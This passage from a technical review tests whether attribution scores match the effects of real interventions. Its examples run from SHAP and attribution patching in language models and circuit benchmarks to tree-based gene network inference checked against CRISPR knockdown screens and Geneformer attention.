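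In another test, 40 models got at most two of eight films right after the output of T4 and T5 was silenced, but two models still got at least six right. The search added one type at a time and may have missed sets that work, so its 25 failures don't prove that half the models lack a small circuit. The silencing test doesn't have this weakness, but it also removes 8 of the 34 cell types that feed the output. An explanation of one trained model therefore can't be taken as an explanation of the others, and several circuits can produce the same behaviour even within one model.

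All of these effects occur within the simulation, so predictions about a living fly would need to be tested in flies. In the 50 models, only 190 of the 400 T4 and T5 cells tested preferred a direction within 45° of the one the corresponding cell prefers in a real fly, compared with 100 expected by chance.

### SHAP scores for the features of a language model

In language models, researchers often score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single activations or connections. Its encoder turns a layer's list of activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature activities $a_i$, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from them:

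$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a constant. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few active features, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. Ablating feature $i$ removes $a_i d_i$ from the sum, and steering adds a chosen multiple of $d_i$.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions for such features in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7 and sentences from film reviews. The attributions were for the predictions of two probes, which are separate classifiers trained to predict from the features whether a review is positive. One was a linear probe with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network with 74% accuracy. They then steered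 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active reasonably often. For each, they measured how far GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" moved relative to its logit for "awful".

The scores explain the probe, while the interventions act on GPT-2. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the scores misdescribe the probe, or that they describe it correctly but GPT-2 uses different features. The study measures these two mismatches together.

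| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP (identical to the two gradient methods) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | gradient × distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |
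| Neural network | size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | no sign |

An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of the four are the same number because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × distance are mathematically identical for a linear model. Counting them once leaves two significant results out of four, and two out of seven for the neural network.

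None of the attribution methods predicted the direction of the effects. For the linear probe, this failure has little to do with GPT-2 and results from how the scores were averaged. In a single sentence, feature $j$ has a SHAP score of $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean over 100 background sentences. The study averaged these signed scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset. If both samples were very large, the average of $x_j - \mu_j$ would be close to zero. Its sign is mostly due to chance, so the sign of the averaged score carries almost no information about the feature.

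The probe weight does not have this problem, because steering a feature by $\alpha$ changes the linear probe's output by $w_j\alpha$. The weight therefore gives the direction of the effect on the probe, and its correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect on GPT-2 mainly measures the second gap, between the probe and the language model. As in *FlyHack*, the score that fits the intervention predicts its effect better.

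Part of the 0.256 correlation in size may arise because the experiment steered features with high typical activity more strongly, and such features also tend to have larger SHAP scores. A check with equal steering steps covered only 20 features, as did the single-feature ablations for the dataset as a whole, and 20 is too few to detect a moderate correlation.

SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated active features and compared the effects with that sentence's scores. The average correlation was 0.202 in size and 0.144 in direction for the linear probe, and 0.077 and 0.094 for the neural network. They emphasise that these scores predict direction better than averaged scores do, but averaged scores are a weak baseline if their signs are mostly chance.

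For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed much better with each other than with the effects of the interventions. The correlations between their rankings were 0.42 for SHAP and gradient × distance, 0.62 for SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.80 for the two gradient methods. All three describe the same probe relative to a similar baseline, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is faithful to GPT-2.

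The researchers created sentence pairs by deleting emotional words or by appending a short clause with such a word to neutral sentences. They then tested whether the features that had changed scored higher than randomly chosen ones. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, which is hardly better than chance. GPT-2's own output nevertheless moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

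Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, but the experiment's design allows two other explanations. First, the experiment ablates features in the edited sentence, where a deleted word's feature may already be inactive, leaving nothing to ablate or score. Second, an inserted word is always at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the study reads the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Inserting words in the middle of sentences would show how much position matters.

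### Single components in larger models

Studies of larger language models mostly test attribution patching by comparing it with activation patching in the same model, so they don't need a probe. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used 100 pairs of prompts from the task with Mary and John to test both attribution patching and their own method, relevance patching. Relevance patching changes how the backward pass treats certain operations. For an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, the ratio at $a = 3$ is ⅓, which gives the correct effect of setting $a$ to zero.

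The table shows Pearson correlations with activation patching for four of the eight models. Each cell lists attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention | MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
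| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching was more accurate than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. A few components may account for some of attribution patching's very low values. In GPT-2 Small, for example, its estimate for the first MLP is far off. Neither method did well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. One model is not enough to tell whether size is the reason, but the result shows that a correlation of 0.95 in GPT-2 does not guarantee a high correlation in other models.

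Results from robotics also vary between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In GR00T N1.7, their results had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

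Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove such errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on one prompt often share a sign, and that the same components tend to have similar errors on other prompts. These patterns also make the errors easier to correct. On a single prompt, the researchers measure a sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the other components.

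In Gemma-2-9B, the single-prompt correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Correcting with errors learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual recall task. Tests of the single-prompt correction covered models with up to 32 billion parameters.

*Weight Patching* (2026), which exchanges weights between models instead of activations between prompts, recommends gradient estimates for screening but not as a substitute for the exact intervention. The other studies support the same use. A researcher can use attribution patching to choose candidates and then measure their effects directly, but will miss components whose effects the estimates wrongly put near zero.

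### Circuits in language models

Many researchers want to find a small circuit that carries out a whole task. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests this directly. It keeps the connections in a proposed circuit $C$ and gives all the others counterfactual replacements. If $m$ is the preference for the correct answer, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

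where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark measures how far $f$ is from 1, on average over many circuit sizes, so lower results are better. Some of them follow, for methods that score each connection.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B |
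| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Scores for counterfactual replacement did better than scores for mean replacement. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test itself uses counterfactual replacement. This result agrees with the main result of *FlyHack*, which came from a very different kind of network.

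The approximations often found better circuits than activation patching, which measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that activation patching did worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when thousands change together, as in the OR example and in Dhawan's attempt to isolate circuits. In their test on a model with a known, planted circuit, activation patching had an AUROC of only 0.28. Using too few examples would tend to pull this value towards 0.5, not below it, so the cause is probably more systematic.

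Attribution patching can find circuits well despite its poor correlations in the study of relevance patching, because a circuit only needs to include the right connections, whereas a high Pearson correlation also requires the right effect sizes. In GPT-2 Small, for example, attribution patching found nearly faithful circuits for the same kind of sentence on which its correlation for MLPs was 0.20. Dhawan's AUROC and Spearman values differed for a similar reason.

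*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which several teams improved on these methods. One team averaged the scores of different methods. Another noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so it removed connections whose sign was unstable when it resampled the data. Both approaches matched or beat the earlier results in most tests. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the filtering method did much worse than plain attribution patching, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

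The benchmark also reports the average of $f$ itself, which is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. For the names task in Gemma-2, circuits from integrated gradients reached 3.20. These circuits favour the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model because they leave out components that work against it. They might help someone improve the model's performance, but they misrepresent how it normally behaves.

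### Checks on attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to which others as a model produced an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a graph in which a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". Researchers calculate such graphs in a replacement model, a network that imitates the original but is easier to interpret. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, the replacement model uses sparse features, holds the prompt's attention patterns fixed and treats information flow through the residual stream as linear.

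This makes the contributions easy to calculate, but they describe the replacement model rather than the original. Changing the Texas feature inside the replacement model would test little, because the graph already follows from that model's equations. The Texas study therefore changed the features and measured the effect on the original model's output. Such a test can expose a path that exists only in the replacement model, and it can reveal the influence of attention patterns, which are free to change in the original model.

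*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same idea to FLUX.1, a model that generates images. It ablates one feature at a time in the original model and compares the resulting change in a later feature with the influence that the graph predicted. It reports that the match was about as good as in an earlier test of a language model, although the two tests were not identical. The example plots use absolute values, so they can reveal errors in the size of an influence but not in its sign (whether one feature raises or lowers another).

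## Tree-based gene networks tested by gene perturbation

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, usually as a template for making a protein. Some of these proteins, called transcription factors, switch other genes on and off, so genes regulate one another. Biologists represent this as a gene regulatory network, a graph with a link from each regulator to each gene it controls. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of many cells, and tree ensembles are a standard tool for inferring the network from these counts. The inferred links are feature attributions that people interpret as causal, and experiments that disable genes can test whether they are.

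### From feature importances to links

GENIE3, which Huynh-Thu and colleagues published in 2010, trains a random forest to predict one target gene's expression (the amount of its RNA) in each cell from the expression of all the other genes. The importance of gene $i$ in this forest, typically its split gain, becomes the score of the link from $i$ to the target. GENIE3 repeats this for every gene, ranks all the links together by score, and builds the network from those at the top. GRNBoost2 follows the same steps with gradient boosting, which is faster. Some newer methods infer links from the attention weights of neural networks, but *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) still describes the two tree methods as the dominant baselines.

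A good predictor of a gene need not regulate it. Suppose gene A activates gene B, and B activates gene C. With expression measured as a deviation from the average,

$$B = A + U_B, \qquad C = B + U_C$$

where $A$ and the two noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. Predicting B from A alone leaves an error with a variance of 1, but predicting it from C alone leaves only ⅔. A forest for B will therefore tend to rely more on C, and GENIE3 will score the false link from C to B above the true link from A to B. The forest for A adds another false link, from B to A. A has no regulator here, but in the widely used scikit-learn software the importances for each target add up to 1, so some gene always gets the credit. The breakfast example had the same problem, since glucose predicts diabetes well because diabetes raises it. Disabling C in real cells would expose the false link from C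 to B, because B would not respond.

### Pooled CRISPR screens as randomised experiments

A pooled CRISPR screen disables many different genes in one dish of cells. Researchers prepare a mixture of guides, short RNA molecules that each match the DNA of one gene. Viruses carry the guides into the cells, at a dose low enough that most infected cells get only one. In one version, CRISPR interference, the guide leads a protein to its gene, and the protein blocks the cell from copying that gene into RNA. This lowers the gene's expression (a "knockdown") without cutting the DNA. Cells that receive guides matching no gene serve as controls. Sequencing then identifies the guide and the RNA in each cell.

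Chance determines which guide enters which cell, much as the coin flip determined which buildings had to ban cats. Differences in gene expression between cells with a guide against gene A and control cells therefore estimate world-level effects. These are effects of receiving the guide, and they equal the effects of silencing gene A only if the guide fully silences A and affects nothing else.

Knockdown is often incomplete and varies from cell to cell, which shrinks the measured effects. A guide can also attach to a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere and silence a second gene, and researchers would then attribute that gene's effects to gene A. Using several guides for the same gene helps detect this, because different guides rarely share an unintended target.

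Cell death is harder to correct for. If cells need gene A to survive, those in which the guide works best die or stop dividing before anyone sequences them. The survivors include too many cells with a weak knockdown and too many that could cope without A for some other reason, so they are not a random sample even though the guides were assigned at random.

### CausalBench

In *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) used such a screen to test methods that infer gene networks. Their benchmark, CausalBench, contains control cells and over 200,000 perturbed cells from two human cell lines, K562 (from a leukaemia) and RPE1 (from the retina). According to an earlier version of the paper, *CausalBench* (2022), they kept only perturbations with strong effects, which left 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. They also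 discarded every cell in which the target gene's expression was above the 10th percentile of its expression in control cells.

This last filter removes cells in which the guide failed, but it selects cells by their expression of the target, which is measured after the random assignment. If a guide had no effect, the filter would keep roughly the tenth of the cells that happened to express the target least, and every gene correlated with the target would appear to respond to the knockdown. Chevalley and colleagues also required a knockdown of at least 30%, where they could measure it. This excludes guides with no effect, but the filter can still bias the results for guides that work. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, instead rely on the response to the presence of a guide. Comparing all cells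 that received a guide with the controls preserves the random assignment, but cells with a failed guide dilute the effect, as do patients in a medical trial who are counted as treated but never took their pills.

Nobody knows the true network in these cells, so CausalBench evaluates the inferred links $G$ indirectly. For each link from $i$ to $j$, it compares the expression of $j$ in cells where $i$ was knocked down with its expression in control cells. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average amount by which expression values must shift to turn one distribution into the other:

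$$\text{mean Wasserstein distance} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(i,j)\in G} W_1\bigl(P_j^{\,i\text{ knocked down}},\; P_j^{\,\text{control}}\bigr)$$

The false omission rate is the share of gene pairs with no path between them in the inferred network for which knocking down one gene still has a statistically significant effect on the other. A short list of strong links tends to have a high Wasserstein distance and a high false omission rate, so both measures matter. A separate biological evaluation compares the links with databases of protein complexes, protein interactions and transcription factor binding sites.

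In the 2022 results, GRNBoost ranked first in K562 and second in RPE1. It found many real interactions, but also many false ones. Causal-discovery methods, which search for a graph that explains the dependencies in the data, generally did no better. Methods that also received the perturbed cells did no better either. GIES, which is designed for interventional data, did no better than GES, the version that uses only control cells.

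This is weaker evidence against causal discovery than it seems. GES, GIES and several other methods could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into subsets, ran the methods on each and combined the results. When a gene's regulator was in a different subset, the regulator became a hidden confounder, and most of these methods rely on there being none.

The organisers then held a competition for methods that make better use of the perturbed cells, and the 2025 version includes the best entries. Two of them, Mean Difference and Guanlab, did well in both cell lines and both evaluations. Mean Difference ranks each pair by how much the average expression of $j$ changes when $i$ is knocked down, which is almost what the statistical evaluation measures. The test set also contains the same perturbations as the training set, in different cells, so a high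 score for Mean Difference mainly shows that the responses are reproducible.

Another entry, BetterBoost, improved on GRNBoost with little contribution from the tree importances, because it used the experimental result instead wherever one was available. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, explain that it ranks links by the p-value of a test for a response to the knockdown. It uses GRNBoost's importance scores only to break ties and to rank genes that nobody knocked down. BetterBoost did well in the statistical evaluation but not in the biological one.

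The 2025 version also tested GRNBoost restricted to links that start at known transcription factors. The paper reports a much lower false omission rate and explains that the restriction misses many interactions. Missing interactions would raise the rate, so "lower" is probably an error.

### A tree ensemble trained on correlations

Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PSGRN*, give a full account of the method behind the Guanlab entry. It uses a tree ensemble but does not interpret importances as links:

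1. For each ordered pair of genes, PSGRN takes the cells in which gene $i$ was knocked down, adds an equal number of control cells, and calculates the correlation between $i$ and $j$. It labels the pair as a link if the correlation is above 0.1 in absolute value.
2. It describes each pair by four averages, the expression of $i$ and of $j$ in control cells and in cells where $i$ was knocked down.
3. It trains a boosted ensemble of very small trees to predict the labels from these averages, applies it to the same pairs, and keeps the 1,000 or 5,000 pairs with the highest predicted probability.

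Song and colleagues call the refinement iterative, although PSGRN runs these steps only once. A single pass can still correct some labels, because trees that receive only four averages cannot reproduce all the noise in the correlations. Two of the averages are the expression of $j$ with and without the knockdown, so the trees' inputs are also enough to calculate the Mean Difference score.

The next table shows the mean Wasserstein distance when methods receive between a quarter and all of the perturbation data. Higher values are better, and random pairs should score about zero.

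| Method | K562 | RPE1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSGRN, top 1,000 pairs | 0.325 | 0.377 |
| The 1,000 most correlated pairs | 0.293 | 0.326 |
| GRNBoost | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| DCDI-G, a causal-discovery method | 0.105 | 0.103 |

Simply taking the most correlated pairs gives most of PSGRN's advantage over GRNBoost. These correlations differ from ordinary ones because half of the cells received a guide against $i$ by chance, so a correlation across the mixture partly reflects the effect of $i$ on $j$.

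In the biological evaluation for K562, databases supported 67% of PSGRN's 5,000 links, compared with 52% for GRNBoost. Some of this gap may arise because PSGRN's labels are correlations and one of the databases, STRING, counts shared expression patterns as evidence of an interaction. PSGRN found only 6.4% of the interactions in the databases, and GRNBoost found only 2.7%.

Song and colleagues' most demanding test withheld all cells for some of the knocked-down genes, so a method had to predict the results of experiments it had no data on. Mean Difference cannot do this. PSGRN's Wasserstein distance was on average 127% higher than GRNBoost's. This is better evidence than the main results that a method has learned something general about which genes affect which.

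### Six methods on simulated and real cells

In simulated cells, researchers know every link. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, simulated the production and decay of RNA, knocked down each gene in turn and ran several methods on the results. They report an F-score, which combines precision (the share of inferred links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that a method infers) and gives more weight to precision. In networks of ten genes without measurement noise, the scores were:

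| Method | How it infers links | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVICI | neural network trained on simulated networks | 0.92 |
| DCDI | fits a loop-free causal model to all cells | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | ranks responses to knockdown | 0.80 |
| GIES | searches step by step for the best-fitting graph | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | tree importances | 0.53 |

GRNBoost2 reversed many links, as expected from the example with genes A, B and C. Mean Difference added false links where one gene affects another only through a third.

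With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference became the best method, with an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking) of 0.62. AVICI had scored 0.83 without noise. The noise hardly affected Mean Difference or GRNBoost2.

Sprengel and Velten also ran the methods on melanoma cells from a screen that targeted 248 genes, 221 of which remained after quality control. The resulting networks had little in common. For any two methods that could handle all 221 genes, at most 4.8% of the links in either network were in both. Mean Difference again had the best scores against the measured responses. The transcription factor STAT1 provides a clearer check because biologists know that it activates the MHC class I genes, which help the immune system recognise infected cells. GRNBoost2 and GIES placed some of these genes upstream of STAT1, as if they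 regulated it.

### Seven controlled faults

Real data have many problems at once, which makes it hard to know why a method fails. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues therefore simulated networks of 25 genes in 800 cells and introduced one problem at a time, at five levels of severity. The problems were dropout (expression values wrongly recorded as zero), hidden common causes, a mixture of two cell types, feedback loops, dense networks, small samples and links that change strength as cells develop. The simulations included no knockdowns, so the methods had to infer the links from observational data alone.

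The study compared GENIE3 with two measures of association, Pearson correlation and mutual information (which also detects nonlinear relationships), and with three causal-discovery methods. PC removes the link between two genes if they are independent given other genes. GES adds links as long as they improve the fit enough. NOTEARS fits a linear equation for each gene while requiring that the links form no loops. The table gives the AUPRC on clean data, first ignoring the direction of links and then counting it. It then gives the change in the first value under the heaviest dropout and with 16 hidden common causes.

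| Method | Clean, undirected | Clean, directed | 80% dropout | Hidden causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 0.811 | 0.412 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Mutual information | 0.813 | 0.414 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| GENIE3 | 0.895 | 0.479 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| PC | 0.923 | 0.468 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| GES | 0.944 | 0.911 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| NOTEARS | 0.992 | 0.989 | −0.46 | −0.34 |

The paper highlights that causal methods exceeded 0.94 on clean data, which is true of NOTEARS and GES but not of PC. The directed AUPRC values matter more for tree importances. A correlation is the same in both directions, so counting direction roughly halves its AUPRC, from 0.811 to 0.412. GENIE3 scores each direction separately, yet its AUPRC also falls by almost half. Its importances identify connected gene pairs well but contain hardly any information about which gene regulates which.

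When dropout removed 80% of the values, Pearson correlation, PC, GES and NOTEARS all scored between 0.51 and 0.53, while GENIE3 fell to about 0.22. A random ranking would score about 0.10. If dropout affected a gene and its regulator independently, both would keep their values in only about 32 of the 800 cells, which gives the trees few cells from which to learn the relationship.

Some of this collapse may be due to how the simulator represents dropout. Its expression values average zero and about half are negative, so replacing a low value with zero moves it to the middle of the range. In real RNA counts, zero is the lowest possible value and still suggests low expression. Sprengel and Velten simulated counts of this kind, and their dropout did little harm to GRNBoost2. The two studies used different tree methods and amounts of dropout, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a reason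 not to assume that GENIE3 fails this badly on real cells.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also classified the errors. They took as many top-scoring links as the true network contains and counted how many were true, reversed, confounded (the two genes share an ancestor in the network but have no direct link) or spurious. With the strongest feedback, about 70% of the links from NOTEARS were true and 3% were reversed. For Pearson correlation, 23% were true and 23% were reversed, because a symmetric score puts both directions of each pair on the list. Under every fault, fewer than 16% of the links from either NOTEARS or GES were reversed. In the densest networks, about 62% of the links from GES were confounded, compared with 30% for NOTEARS.

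In a dense network, a few early genes are ancestors of almost all the others, so nearly any false link counts as confounded, whatever led the method to infer it. The hidden common causes are not part of the network, so a false link that they create counts as spurious unless the two genes also share a recorded ancestor.

When the researchers combined dropout, hidden causes and density, performance fell by less than the sum of the separate drops, which they interpret as a sign that the faults share failure modes. But for mutual information the separate drops add up to 1.60 on a scale that ends at 1, so the combined drop had to be smaller. The score of a random ranking also rises with density, from about 0.05 in the sparsest networks to 0.30 in the densest. With all three faults at their worst, mutual information scored 0.30, no better than a random ranking.

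### Equal noise and the causal order

The high directed scores of NOTEARS and GES depend on a feature of the simulator. The noise has the same variance in every gene, which can reveal the causal order. Suppose gene A regulates gene B with a weight of 0.8:

$$B = 0.8A + U_B, \qquad \text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}(U_B) = 1, \qquad \text{Var}(B) = 1.64$$

A model in which B regulates A can fit the same data equally well, but only if the noise variances are unequal, at 1.64 for B and 0.61 for A. NOTEARS minimises the total squared error plus a small penalty on the weights. The total error is $1 + 1 = 2$ in the true direction and $1.64 + 0.61 = 2.25$ in the reverse direction, so NOTEARS selects the true direction. If a researcher first rescales both genes to a variance of 1, the total error is $1 + 0.61 = 1.61$ in both directions and no longer distinguishes them.

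The study's version of GES uses this clue directly by sorting the genes by variance before looking for regulators. The clue also improves the undirected scores. Regressing a gene on the genes before it in the causal order picks out its regulators, whereas including later genes can introduce false links.

PC's independence tests give the same results after rescaling, so PC gives a fairer estimate of what causal reasoning adds. Its undirected AUPRC on clean data was 0.923, not far above GENIE3's 0.895. In a second set of simulations with nonlinear effects, PC scored 0.979 and GENIE3 0.967. The study extracted no directions from PC, so it does not show how well a causal method would orient links without help from the variances. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues say they chose a simulator that favours causal methods to see what makes those methods fail. Their results are more useful for that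 purpose than for choosing between methods. Rerunning the simulations with every gene scaled to a variance of 1 would show how much the ranking depends on the variances.

In real cells, a gene's variance also depends on how strongly the cell expresses it and how efficiently sequencing captures its RNA. Yet Sortnregress, which regresses each gene on the genes with lower variance, ranked first in RPE1 and third in K562 in the 2022 version of CausalBench. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that variances contain causal information that most methods fail to use. The high rankings could also come from the use of the Wasserstein distance, which is in units of expression. The same relative change produces a larger distance in a gene that varies more, and every link from Sortnregress points to the gene with the higher variance.

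### Direct and indirect responses

If knocking down gene A changes gene C, then A affects C, at least under the conditions of the experiment. But this does not show that A regulates C directly, which is what a link in a gene regulatory network means. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical evaluation cannot distinguish direct from indirect effects. They expect direct effects to be stronger, which may be true on average but can easily be false in a particular case. Suppose A regulates B with a weight of 0.9, B regulates C with a weight of 0.9, and A regulates D with a weight of 0.3. Lowering A by 1 then lowers C by 0.81 and D by only 0.3, so ranking links by response puts the false link from A to C above the true link from A to D.

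Indirect responses seem to be common in the CausalBench data. Song and colleagues report false omission rates for K562 of 0.82 with 1,000 links and 0.85 with 5,000. These are probably values of one minus the rate, which is what their figures plot, because a longer list should omit fewer effects. If so, 15% to 18% of the unlinked pairs respond significantly, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A typical knockdown would then change the expression of roughly 65 to 85 of the other 621 genes, few of which are likely to be direct targets. One of the most connected genes in PSGRN's network is RPL8, which encodes part of the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins. Losing it disturbs the whole cell, so many genes respond even though RPL8 is not a transcription factor.

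With enough knockdowns, it is possible to separate direct from indirect effects mathematically. Let $W_{ij}$ be the direct effect of gene $i$ on gene $j$ and $T_{ij}$ the total effect that a knockdown measures, with $T_{ii} = 1$. In a linear network without loops,

$$T = (I - W)^{-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = I - T^{-1}$$

In the example, the total effect of A on C is 0.81, and the calculation correctly gives a direct effect of 0. But measurement errors in $T$ carry over into its inverse, so in practice a method must also assume that most direct effects are zero. Inverse sparse regression, which Brown and colleagues applied to 788 genes in K562 cells, takes this approach.

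The calculation works only if the data include every intermediate gene. If nobody had measured B, the calculation would give 0.81 as the direct effect of A on C. Some intermediate steps, such as one protein activating another, cannot be seen in RNA measurements. A may also regulate C even if C does not respond to the knockdown, because the knockdown may have been too weak or a second regulator may have compensated for the loss of A.

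To test a particular link, a biologist can knock down A in cells engineered to produce B at a constant rate. If C no longer responds, its response depended on the change in B. If C still responds, A must also affect C in another way, either directly or through a gene that the biologist did not hold constant.

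## Neural networks for genomics tested in the model and in the cell

Researchers can test the same attribution from a genomics neural network separately in the cell and in the network. A knockdown in the cell can refute a link that the network predicted between two genes, but it does not show what the prediction relied on. To find that out, researchers can change the trained network's input or internal parts and run it again.

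### Four possible results

Suppose an attribution gives a high score to a stretch of DNA near a gene. A researcher scrambles that stretch in the network's input and records the gene's predicted activity. In a second experiment, the researcher silences the same stretch in living cells and measures the gene's real activity.

| Network's output | Gene's activity in the cell | What the results mean |
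| --- | --- | --- |
| changes | changes | The network relies on something that also matters in the cell. |
| changes | stays the same | The network relies on a stand-in for the real cause, or on a quirk of the measurements. |
| stays the same | changes | The network misses a real cause. |
| stays the same | stays the same | The attribution is wrong about both. |

The first result is encouraging only if the two changes have the same direction and a similar size, since a network that predicts a rise where the cell shows a fall also belongs in the first row. Results that show no change in the network or the cell are less certain than they look, because redundancy can hide an effect in either system. A second stretch of DNA may take over in the cell, as a second input does in the OR model.

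### Gene links from attention

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but their tokens are genes instead of words. Their training rewards them for predicting part of a cell's gene expression from the rest. In each layer, attention heads assign a weight to every pair of genes, which determines how much information about one gene goes into the representation of the other. Researchers combine these weights over many cells to get one score for each ordered pair, and interpret the highest scores as regulatory links.

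Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested such links from Geneformer against a CRISPR interference screen with over 640,000 K562 cells and 2,024 silenced genes. For each of 280 knockdowns that allowed a comparison, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their link score and calculated how well the ranking separated genes that responded from those that did not. The main analysis used attention from layer 13, chosen beforehand on brain data. A second analysis used another cell line, RPE1.

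| Score | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level features combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The three gene-level features are a gene's variance, its average expression and how often sequencing misses it. None of them depends on which gene the experimenters silenced. In K562, each one alone had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.88, higher than either kind of link. Adding attention to the combined features changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 and by +0.0001 in RPE1.

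### How a baseline can win without knowing any link

Some genes respond to many different knockdowns, and a score that identifies them does well whichever gene the experimenters silence. Imagine 1,000 genes, of which 100 are excitable and respond to one knockdown in five, while the other 900 respond to one in a hundred. A typical knockdown then changes 20 excitable genes and 9 others. A score of 1 for every excitable gene and 0 for the rest marks 69% of the genes that change (20 of 29) and 8% of those that do not (80 of 971). Its AUROC is

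$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.69 - 0.08) \approx 0.80$$

although it contains no information about which gene affects which. Variance can act as such a score in real data, partly because a gene that varies a lot more easily passes the threshold for counting as a response.

Testing which knockdowns affect each responding gene, one gene at a time, would remove this advantage, because any gene-level score would then be constant and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Kendiukhov instead matched each responding gene with non-responding genes of similar expression and variance. Attention still had an AUROC of 0.609 in the matched K562 data, but it again added nothing to the gene-level features. Attention probably reflected gene-level differences that remained after matching, since it should have added something if the matching had removed them all.

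Most responses to a knockdown are likely to be indirect, so attention could identify direct targets and still score poorly here. A check on 54 transcription factors in RPE1 gives little support to this explanation. Against a database of known direct targets, attention had an average AUROC of 0.559, compared with 0.540 for correlation.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that the evaluation has no decisive positive control. One candidate would be a link score based on the measured responses in half of the cells and used to predict the responses in the other half. If that score added nothing to the gene-level features, the test could not detect information about links.

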